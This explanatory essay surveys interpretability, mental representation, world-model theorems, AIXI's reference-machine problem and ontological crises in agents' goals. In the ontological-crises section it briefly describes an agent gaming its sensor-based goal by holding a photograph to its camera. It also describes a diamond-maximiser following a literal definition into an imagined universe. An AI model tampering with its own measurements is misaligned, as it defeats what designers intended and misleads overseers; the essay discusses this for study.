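Confirming that a network uses one variable, or encodes sentences in a certain way, leaves much of what it does unexplained. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is optimistic about explaining more. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that a network's neurons are mostly understandable. Some neurons had discouraged researchers, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames such cases largely on design flaws in early networks and on weak tools. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer are easy to interpret.

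If this holds widely, researchers could use the strictest kind of map, which pairs variables directly with neurons. Such maps generally scored worst in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, but the small network tested there, which compares items, is a poor guide to a modern image model. A neuron that is easy to label still needs testing, because knowing that it responds to cups does not tell us what the rest of the network does with its output.

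Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

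According to Lindsey, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers increasingly need to read the activations. Translating activations into ordinary text is proving easier than giving a full account of them. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, although the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a translation is a conceptual description. If it reads "the cup is in the cupboard", a researcher can edit the activations until it reads "the cup is on the counter", and then watch where the robot goes.

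## Thought without current contact with the world

A robot's activations may translate as "the cup is in the cupboard" while the robot faces the sink, with the cupboard shut behind it. This example shows that an agent can keep track of something it isn't currently perceiving. It does not support two stronger claims that are easily confused with this one. The first is that an agent's thoughts could have the same content in a different environment, but it is unclear which cup the same activations would be about in another house. The second is that an agent could think without ever having had senses, but this robot saw the cup before the door closed.

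### Running a model offline

When people reach for a cup, they make many corrections to the movement within the first 70 milliseconds, even though signals from the muscles and joints take 200 to 500 milliseconds to influence it. These figures come from *Computational Thinkers*, a set of University of Edinburgh slides based on work by the philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush. Clark and Grush explain the fast corrections by proposing an *emulator*, a circuit that receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the feedback that the body is about to send. The brain can use this prediction to correct the movement without waiting for the feedback.

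Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, explains how an agent could combine the prediction with the feedback when it arrives. He uses the Kalman filter, an engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For a hand moving along a line, a simplified version is

prediction = last estimate + expected movement

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

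The number *K* is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the senses are more reliable than the prediction. Suppose the last estimate was 10 cm and the command should move the hand 5 cm, so the prediction is 15 cm. If the sensed position is 17 cm and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 15.5 cm. The agent relies entirely on its senses if *K* is 1 and ignores them if *K* is 0.

Setting *K* to 0 and blocking the commands from reaching the muscles lets the emulator run *offline*. Grush thinks this is how people imagine movements, and compares it to a pilot in a flight simulator. One simulated robot in the Edinburgh slides learned to predict its next view from its current view and its latest command. It could then switch off its eyes and legs and go through the views it would have had walking around an object.

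The evidence is better for emulators that guide real movements than for offline ones. In an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), people moved a hand that they could not see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew for movements of up to about a second, then shrank. This fits an estimate that begins as pure prediction and improves as feedback comes in. As evidence for offline use, Grush cites the finding that imagining an action takes about as long as doing it. He also cites the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran's observation that people who still feel an amputated limb often cannot move this phantom limb if the real one was paralysed before the amputation, perhaps because the emulator had learned that commands to the limb had no effect.

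### Enactivist replies

Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent, or things with no obvious physical feature in common, such as the Pope's belongings. Their argument challenged people who, like Brooks, had built simple robots without internal stand-ins for the world and drawn conclusions about all intelligence. *Enactivists*, who explain thinking through an organism's active interaction with its surroundings, have answered it in several ways.

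Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, denies that the emulator used in reaching is detached from anything. It runs slightly ahead of the feedback, but it needs the current command and the feedback from a moment before. He quotes Clark and Grush's concession that its states are "not fully decouplable from ongoing environmental input". Gallagher is right about reaching, but the simulated robot had shut off its input altogether.

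In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin argue that an object's absence does not by itself mean that representation is involved. A woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years may still take the same curve in the dark after someone removes it. If she didn't need a representation of the sideboard when it was there, its removal has not given her one. Likewise, if seeing a cup involves no representation and imagining one partly re-enacts seeing it, then imagining involves none either. On this view, whether representation is involved when an object is absent depends on whether it is involved in perception, so the dispute has to be settled for perception first.

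The argument shows that absence does not *logically* require a representation. But the woman only repeats an old movement, whereas the robot that remembers a cup can plan a new route to it, tell its owner where it is, or decide to use a glass instead. A single state that guides all these actions while the cup is out of sight functions as a stand-in for the cup, whatever perception turns out to involve.

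Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, points out that surroundings usually supply the missing information. A first-time visitor at Malpensa airport receives no signal from Milan Cathedral, 60 km away, but she can get there by following signs and metro maps. She still has to look for signs to the cathedral rather than the toilets, and Facchin says his argument does not cover how she does this. He also sets aside dreams, where surroundings give little help.

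Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, see memory and planning as extensions of skilled activity in an environment full of tools and customs. They add that computers, unlike living things, have no purposes of their own and so must rely on internal representations and goals from their programming. So even if they are right about people, their view is compatible with the robot having an internal stand-in for the cup.

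Many defenders of offline thought agree that its materials come from the body. *Six views of embodied cognition* (Wilson, 2002) includes the claim that offline thinking is "body based" among six claims made under the name of embodied cognition. According to the Edinburgh slides, an emulator's states likewise get their content from earlier dealings with the world. On that view, an agent can think about an absent cup only because it, or something it learned from, has had contact with cups.

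### The world-model theorem

Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, asks why a brain would build an inner model of the world if it could use its sensory input to drive behaviour directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with enough different goals would have such a model even if it did use its input this way, because anyone who knew how it would act could work out a predictive model of its environment from that alone.

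"World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains. In the theorem it means an approximation to the probabilities *P(s′ | s, a)*, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
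- The agent observes the whole state and has at least two possible actions.
- It always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. The goals include either-or goals.

The proof uses bets. Suppose that pressing the button on an old coffee machine produces coffee 70% of the time. We give a robot a choice of two ways to succeed. It can beep and then get coffee on *at most k* of its next ten presses, or it can flash a light and then get coffee on *more than k* of them.

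| *k* | Chance of success after beeping | Chance of success after flashing | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |

A perfect agent switches from flashing to beeping when *k* reaches 7, so we can estimate the probability as 7 in 10. We never have to look inside the robot or wait for any coffee. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong point, but longer series of presses make the estimate more accurate. If *p* is the true probability, the error is at most

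√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *p* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.07 if the agent can handle 100 sub-goals and about 0.007 if it can handle 10,000.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that optimise only for the immediate effect of their next action. Such an agent can perform its task perfectly even though its choices give no definite information about the probabilities. In experiments with a simulated 20-state environment, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely, as long as they did well on average.

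Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions, so the agent may sometimes choose at random and need not observe everything. The range of goals is a more serious limitation. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calls the theorem's goals unnatural and studies agents that are optimal for a single reward, whose choices contain only part of the information about their world. A robot that only collects drink cans, like Brooks's Herbert, is closer to these agents.

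The theorem establishes less about thought than the paper's title may suggest. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan, and that it does not settle what the agent knows. An agent could contain all the information needed to simulate an absent situation without ever running the simulation.

The table of probabilities also leaves open what the agent's states are about. The researchers begin with a list of states that they have already named. If a warehouse responded to the robot's actions exactly as the kitchen does, with a crate in place of the cup, the same choices would succeed equally well in both places, and the bets would yield the same table. The table describes how the states lead to one another, which does not determine whether the robot is thinking about cups or crates.

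### The same agent in two worlds

In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Fodor argued that psychologists should explain behaviour as if the outside world made no difference to mental states. (He did not believe solipsism itself, the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind.) His main reason was that mental processes, if they are computations, respond only to the form of a representation. The robot's planner, for example, sends the arm to the counter whenever ON(CUP, COUNTER) is in memory, whether or not there is a cup. Fodor also thought that a psychology of how thoughts relate to things would have to wait for the other sciences. To state a law relating people's thoughts to salt, psychologists would first need chemists to tell them what salt is, and they would need similar help with everything else people think about.

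In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam had already attacked the idea that what is in the head determines meaning. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, an Earth man called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are in the same internal state when they say "water". (Putnam ignores the water in their bodies.) Yet Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

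Putnam argues that people use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them, so the two men referred to different liquids even in 1750. One can object that the word then meant any clear, drinkable liquid found in rivers, and so covered both. But if a chemist had shown Oscar that some clear liquid he called water was a different substance, Oscar would have said that he had been wrong to call it that. Putnam's account seems right for "water", but less so for words such as "drink" or "cup", which apply to things because of their use and not their hidden make-up.

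In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied similar reasoning to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences:

1. A word refers to something only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection with it.
2. The brain's word "vat" has such connections only with states of the computer, not with real vats.
3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking that it is in a real vat.
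4. So the sentence is not true when the brain thinks it.

The conclusion depends on the first step. It shows only that a lifelong victim could not say in these words that she is in a vat, so it remains possible that someone is in one. Someone whose brain was put in the vat last week could say it, because her words would keep the reference they had before.

These examples led philosophers to separate two kinds of content. *Wide content* depends partly on the agent's surroundings or history, and includes what its words refer to. *Narrow content* depends only on what is inside the agent, so exact duplicates always share it. Fodor later suggested that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. The narrow content of "water" would be a rule that gives H₂O for someone on Earth and XYZ for someone on Twin Earth.

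The distinction helps with the robot whose memory an engineer copies into an identical robot next door. Suppose there is a third robot that has never met the other two. By coincidence, it lives in a house laid out like the first, with its own cup in the same place, and its memory is identical to theirs. All three contain the record that cup-22 is *here*, at certain coordinates. If reference depends on causal history, we get:

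| Robot | What it does when asked for cup-22 | Which cup the name is about | Is the record true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Reaches towards the coordinates | The cup in its own kitchen | Yes |
| The copy next door | The same | The original's cup | No, that cup is not here |
| The unrelated robot | The same | The cup in its own kitchen | Yes |

Narrow content explains the second column, and only wide content explains the other two. The copy's name for the cup still refers to the same cup, but its "here" now refers to the neighbour's kitchen, so the record is false. If the copy then sees the neighbour's cup and applies the name cup-22 to it, the name will gradually come to refer to that cup. Philosophers disagree about how long such a change takes.

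So whether thoughts could have the same content in another world depends on whether we mean narrow or wide content. Narrow content is hard to specify. If we describe the narrow content of CUP as "cup", we have used a word that refers to cups, which is wide content. If we describe only how the token CUP affects other tokens and the motors, it is unclear why this counts as content. Fodor avoids the problem by defining narrow content as a function from environments to wide content, but a function that needs an environment before it yields a reference is not yet a thought about anything. An engineer can predict where the robot's arm will go from its internal state alone, but she also has to look at the kitchen to find out whether its memory contains mistakes.

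### Thinkers that have never sensed

The brain in a vat still receives signals, but Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether something could think without any. He argues against the *sense-thought thesis*, on which anything that thinks at some time must have been able to sense then or earlier. He defines sensing broadly to include inputs from outside, sensory experience, picture-like representation and the bodily senses. A *pure thinker* is a being that thinks but has never had any of these, not even mental images.

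The closest historical example is the "floating man" of the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into being fully grown in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna thought that the man would still be aware that he existed. But the floating man has working senses, even though he isn't using them. Chalmers thinks that a human born without senses would almost certainly never learn to think, so he instead imagines an AI system that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

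He argues that we can conceive of such a system without any obvious contradiction, and that what we can conceive of in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference. He then considers whether it is defeated because all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, all thoughts depend on relations to the environment, or all thinking involves the body or action. In each case, he finds good evidence that *some* thinking is like this, but not that all of it is. For example, the Twin Earth thought experiment makes it plausible that thoughts about water depend on the thinker's surroundings, but nobody has described a convincing version for thoughts about the number two.

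A pure thinker's thoughts would still be very limited. Chalmers also considers a pure thinker that can exchange messages in a language, which extends its range:

| Concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Two, and, cause, I | Yes | Yes |
| Water, Barack Obama | Only by description, such as "the person with these characteristics" | Yes, through other speakers |
| Red | Only its place in a structure of colours | Can use the word, but lacks the full concept |
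| That man (over there) | No | Only by taking over another speaker's "that man" |

He calls these beings largely *structuralist* thinkers. They could suppose, as a physicist might, that certain quantities are related by laws, without knowing what it is like to see or touch anything. They would think of space as a mathematical structure, but they might get a concept of time by noticing that their thoughts follow one another.

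Chalmers says that two physically identical thinkers with language, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids by "water". The content of some of their thoughts would still depend on where they were, even though their ability to think would not depend on having seen or felt anything.

He wants to rebut the argument that language models have no genuine thought because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. He denies that genuine thought requires senses, and notes that text input might count as a sense, which would make the other premise false too. He does not conclude that language models think, because they might fail to for other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness. If they do think, he expects a model without senses to have at best a partial grasp of concepts such as red.

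Externalists can reply that Chalmers has imagined a system with meaningful thoughts without explaining what gives them their meaning. We can imagine a sealed machine whose states change in the pattern of a proof about primes, but that pattern, like the gate in the robot's hand, has more than one reading. On a teleosemantic view, a history of selection could decide between the readings, but only if something had made some of the machine's results better than others. Chalmers believes a concept such as "and" gets its content from its role in the thinker's reasoning. If the thinker really accepts some statements and rejects others, that could fix which of its states means "true". Externalists will then ask what makes a change in a sealed machine an act of accepting, and imagining the machine does not answer this.

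Kiverstein and Rietveld's embodied reply goes further, holding that things have meaning for a living creature because they help or harm its efforts to stay alive, and that a sealed machine that needs nothing has no such point of view. Chalmers answers that this may describe how thinking works in animals without being what thinking *is*. That is a fair response to evidence about animals, but it is less effective against the theory that all meaning comes from having something at stake. Chalmers grants that his arguments are far from conclusive and that researchers might yet discover a hidden essence of thought that ties it to sensing.

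The externalist objection applies much less to language models than to pure thinkers. A model receives text from people who have seen cups and drunk water, and training favours some of its answers over others. An externalist can therefore deny that a sealed machine could think about anything and still agree with Chalmers that a language model's lack of eyes does not prevent it from referring to water.

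## Separating an agent's software and goals from its physical setting

Engineers routinely separate an agent's software from its surroundings. They copy the cup robot's planner from an old chip to a new one, or train a controller in a simulated kitchen and install it in a real robot. Such transfers work only under certain conditions, and they can leave behind part of what made the agent competent or gave its goals a definite meaning.

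### Conditions for transfer

A program can move to a new chip if a compiler or interpreter turns each of its instructions into operations that have the same effect there. This is a practical use of multiple realisability. The new chip also needs enough memory and, in a robot, enough speed. A slow planner still produces correct plans, but a robot whose controller takes a second to react to a slipping cup will drop it.

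Moving a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state, from a simulation to a robot is harder, because nobody built the real kitchen to match the simulated one. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, state a condition under which a policy for a simplified environment also works in the full one. Let *π* translate each full state *s′* into a simplified state. Each simplified action *a* then needs a real counterpart *a′* such that, for every *s′*,

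*π(a′(s′))* = *a(π(s′))*

Suppose the simulation contains a corridor with five offices and an action that moves the robot one office to the right. *π* maps the robot's exact position in the real building to the nearest office. If the wheels always carry the robot from near office 2 to near office 3, and likewise for the other offices, a policy that reaches office 5 in the simulation will also reach it in the building. The equation is the commuting diagram from theories of implementation, applied to two environments instead of a chip and a program.

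The robot's sensors must also be good enough to work out *π*, and the goal must depend only on things the simulation includes. If the simulation ignores which way up a cup is, a policy that always succeeds there may put real cups down on their rims. Real floors and cameras satisfy the equation only roughly, so engineers often randomly vary the friction, weights and lighting during training, hoping the real values fall within the range.

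### Computational dualism

René Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact in the brain's pineal gland. Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, accuses AI researchers of a similar mistake, which he calls *computational dualism*. They treat software as the mind and hardware as the body, with an interpreter in place of the gland. He writes an agent's performance as *f₃(f₂(f₁))*, where *f₁* is the software, *f₂* is whatever interprets it, and *f₃* is the body and surroundings. Since performance depends on all three, a claim about the intelligence of *f₁* alone is incomplete.

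This charge is clearly right about a bare string of bits, which may make one chip fetch cups and another crash. But a compiler can compensate for a change of chip, so that the new software and interpreter together behave exactly as the old pair did. Supporting the charge therefore requires a case in which the effect of changing the interpreter is harder to compensate for. Bennett finds one in a mathematical result about an idealised agent called AIXI.

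### The choice of reference machine

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, needs more computation than any real machine could supply. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed to measure the intelligence of any policy in the same way:

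intelligence of a policy = Σ *w(ν)* × *V(ν)*

Here *V(ν)* is the policy's expected reward in environment *ν*, from 0 to 1, and *w(ν)* is the weight of that environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same weights.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In this theory, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an abstract computer that can run any program. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because a translator of fixed length converts programs for one machine into programs for another. The choice therefore changes the limit on a predictor's mistakes only by a constant.

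Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. Their construction runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick any computable policy, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates.
3. Choose a machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

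Suppose the punishing environment has ten times the weight of the usual mixture, and doing nothing brings an expected reward of 0.2. Any other action brings at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the others. AIXI therefore does nothing. While it does nothing, the punishing environment looks exactly like the usual mixture, so AIXI never gets evidence against it. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next item in the series whatever it guesses, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

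With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. If the measure uses a suitable machine instead, "do nothing" can score almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Strange machines like this one could still be allowed under a rule meant to exclude them, such as requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary reference machine. According to Leike and Hutter's calculations, the translator that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the punishing one needs only 4 bits in a case like the one above, or 10 bits if AIXI is to stick to the policy until its expected reward falls to a thousandth. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but "do nothing" is a very short program. Someone also has to choose the reference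 machine.

Other remedies change the agent or restrict the environments. An agent with an extra drive to explore will eventually test whether the punishment is real, although it may walk into a trap it cannot leave. Leike and Hutter note that a bad starting assumption does lose its influence in some classes of environment if no mistake is permanent and the agent looks far enough ahead. A kitchen does not quite meet the first condition, because its cups can break.

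The result supports Bennett's view that every score for a policy depends on further choices, but it gives less support to his complaint about software and hardware. AIXI's reference machine is part of AIXI's definition, not the chip that runs it, and it encodes the agent's starting assumptions about the world. If somebody could run AIXI, they could move it to a different chip without changing those assumptions or its behaviour.

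### One description for agent and environment

Bennett's alternative begins with the possible states of the whole environment, including the agent, rather than with a program. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. An *abstraction layer* is a finite vocabulary of facts, such as all the facts about one computer, and a statement is any group of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together. Inputs, outputs and policies are all statements, so the formalism does not separate software from whatever runs it. Bennett calls this *pancomputational enactivism* because it describes everything in computational terms and treats thinking as happening in body and surroundings together.

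An output completes an input by adding facts to it, and a policy is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs. Several policies usually fit the examples an agent has seen. Bennett recommends the *weakest*, meaning the one contained in the largest number of statements, and argues it is the most likely to work in new cases.

Suppose a robot has learned that it should lift a white cup and should not lift a blue bowl. The policies "lift, cup" and "lift, white" both fit. If each object has one kind and one colour, we can count the statements that contain each policy:

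| Vocabulary, besides "lift" | Contain "lift, cup" | Contain "lift, white" | Weaker policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, bowl; white, blue, grey | 4 | 3 | Lift cups |
| Cup, bowl, plate; white, blue | 3 | 4 | Lift white things |

So the vocabulary can determine what the robot learns, much as the reference machine determines what AIXI does. Bennett can answer that a robot's vocabulary is not arbitrary, since the robot's circuits limit which differences it can register. That is an advantage over AIXI. But his argument for weakness also assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, on the ground that nothing in the environment makes one goal preferable to another. This is still a choice of how to weight the tasks, and it doesn't match how robots are used, since owners ask them for cups more often than for most other things.

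Bennett also derives an upper limit on intelligence, which an agent would reach by using the best possible vocabulary and the weakest correct policy. Real machines fall short of it because their vocabularies are finite. He infers that general AI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. The inference is weak, because a machine could be well below this limit and still be far more capable than people.

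### Competence in the surroundings

Agre and Horswill also study agent and environment together, but they ask which features of the environment make a task easy. They use *lifeworld* for an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it. A cat and a cook can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds. Shoppers don't need to memorise where each shop keeps its butter, because shops keep it with the other dairy products.

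Their main example is Toast, a program that plays a cook in a simulated kitchen. In one run it had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, lay the table and clean up. While butter melted for the omelette it started the toast, and while the bread toasted it laid the table. It did this without a plan or any memory of what it had done. At each moment it did the following:

1. Choose an ingredient that is already cooking or in preparation.
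2. Look up the action that takes it to its next stage.
3. If the action needs tools, find some of the right type.
4. If the tools are clean, perform the action. Otherwise, clean one of them.

This works in a kitchen because an egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, so there is only ever one useful thing to do to it next. It also works because the cook can wash a whisk without disturbing anything else, and because one fresh egg is as good as another.

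A cook without a memory still needs to know which egg it is working on, or it may keep starting new eggs and never finish one. The first version of Toast treated any egg that was no longer whole as in use. A later version kept idle eggs in the refrigerator and eggs in use on the counter or in the pan, so the cook could continue with any egg in front of it. To cook two eggs at once, an agent can give each its own workspace and turn back and forth between them.

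Suppose someone installs the later version in a house where the family keeps its eggs in a bowl on the counter. With the same code, the cook will break eggs that nobody wanted broken. In the first kitchen, the rule about the refrigerator served as a memory of which eggs were in use, but the new house has no such rule. Engineers could instead give the program an internal list of eggs in use. How much of an agent's competence lies outside the agent is therefore partly a design choice, as it was for Brooks's robots.

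Toast is not strong evidence about real kitchens, since Agre and Horswill wrote both the simulated kitchen and the agent that cooks in it, and they don't claim that the design is very general. They also point out that people improvise when customs fail, for instance by opening a lid with the handle of a spoon. But Toast does show that copying a policy exactly is not always enough to copy a skill.

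### Goals stated in an old model

A goal can also depend on its setting because designers have to state it in terms of some model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls such a model an *ontology*. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as basic objects, and its goal is then no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

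Designers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI's reward is defined this way. De Blanc objects that readings are only a proxy for what designers care about, and that an agent may manipulate them. A robot whose goal is for its camera to show a cup on the counter could hold a photograph of one up to the lens.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Each of his models has a finite list of states, a table for each action that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a table of what the agent observes in each state. The procedure is:

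1. Look for a translation *φ* that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state, and for a second translation that goes from old states to new ones.
2. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts for the same action. Do the same in the other direction.
3. Compare the observations that the two models predict in the same way.
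4. Adjust both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible. De Blanc measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states it translates to, weighted by their probabilities.

In his test case, an agent starts out with a model of a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second column below gives the best translation that de Blanc's program found in ten runs, and the last column shows what the same translation would do to a different goal:

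| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But the two models do not correspond exactly. New square 2 translates to old square 2, and a step to the right leads to old square 3. Old square 3 translates back to new square 4 with a probability of about 0.72 and to new square 3 with a probability of 0.28, although the agent would be in new square 3.

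The other goal shows why the translation is not unique. Old square 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits square 3 and the second fits square 4. The procedure favours square 4, but a designer who wanted the robot two steps from the left-hand door would want square 3. Neither model includes information about which description the designer had in mind. The search also stopped at several different translations, depending on where it began. Since the corridor is symmetrical, the mirror image of any translation fits equally well, so the small difference between 50.3% and 49.6% has no significance.

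De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the problem is really many problems of varying difficulty, and that a large group of them involve changes in how fine-grained a model is. The corridor example seems to belong to that group, while the move from atoms to quantum fields also changes the kinds of things the model contains.

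### Diamonds, heat and carbon-14

An agent's goal can carry over when its model of the world becomes more detailed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a *linear ontology translation*, a linear function that turns the features in one model into those in another. If a robot's new model counts mugs and teacups separately, adding the two numbers gives the old number of cups, so a goal about cups still applies. The translation does not work in reverse, because the number of cups does not determine how many are mugs.

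*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses a harder case. Suppose an agent has to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. They know nothing of nuclear physics, so they let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the agent's best explanation is that a giant computer made of ordinary atoms is simulating them. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. It is still pursuing its goal as defined, because the definition covered only carbon atoms that have no parts.

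A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms *are* nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends this as a default: if something we value turns out to consist of certain parts, we should value those parts, in that arrangement, as we valued the whole. People who love warmth can still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, because the motion is the heat. According to the article, consistency alone doesn't require this, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would also be coherent.

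The default also leaves some cases open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the old goal does not determine whether diamond made from it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking how much of our concern for persons should extend to chimpanzees. The decision depends partly on values, so a better match between the two models cannot settle it. De Blanc's procedure would give the doubtful case an average value, whereas Arbital would rather have the agent ask its programmers. But the agent's concept of "programmer" may also need translating.

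An anonymous reader commenting on the diamond article objects that the whole problem comes from writing definitions into a model by hand. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned what diamonds are from experience could use the same method of learning after its physics changed. This is a good objection to the toy example, and it fits Putnam's view that "water" applies to whatever the samples turn out to be. But samples also leave some ambiguity. Pictures of diamonds are caused by cameras and printers as well as by diamonds, and a set of ordinary diamonds doesn't determine whether one made of carbon-14 counts. The commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

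### Concepts that must translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept is certain to survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, but use different internal variables to explain them. Each agent's variables account for everything that *X₁* reveals about *X₂*. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his are, exactly if hers meets two conditions:

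- **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, *X₁* tells you nothing more about *X₂*.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the variable from *X₁* alone, and also from *X₂* alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

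The conditions are enough because *X₁* and *X₂* each reveal Alice's variable. It is therefore part of what they reveal about each other, and Bob's variables must contain all of that. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use a full description of *X₁* as his variable, or one of *X₂*, and Alice's variable is a function of each description only if each part reveals it. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem.

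De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its temperature goal after learning quantum physics, as long as the new model made the same predictions about two chunks of the gas and explained the connection between them. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that the agent will find it or use it to interpret its goal. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that many situations have no such variable. If someone leaves the oven door open, the air near it is much hotter than the air by the window, and the kitchen no longer has a single temperature. The designers would then have to decide which part of the room they wanted to keep warm.
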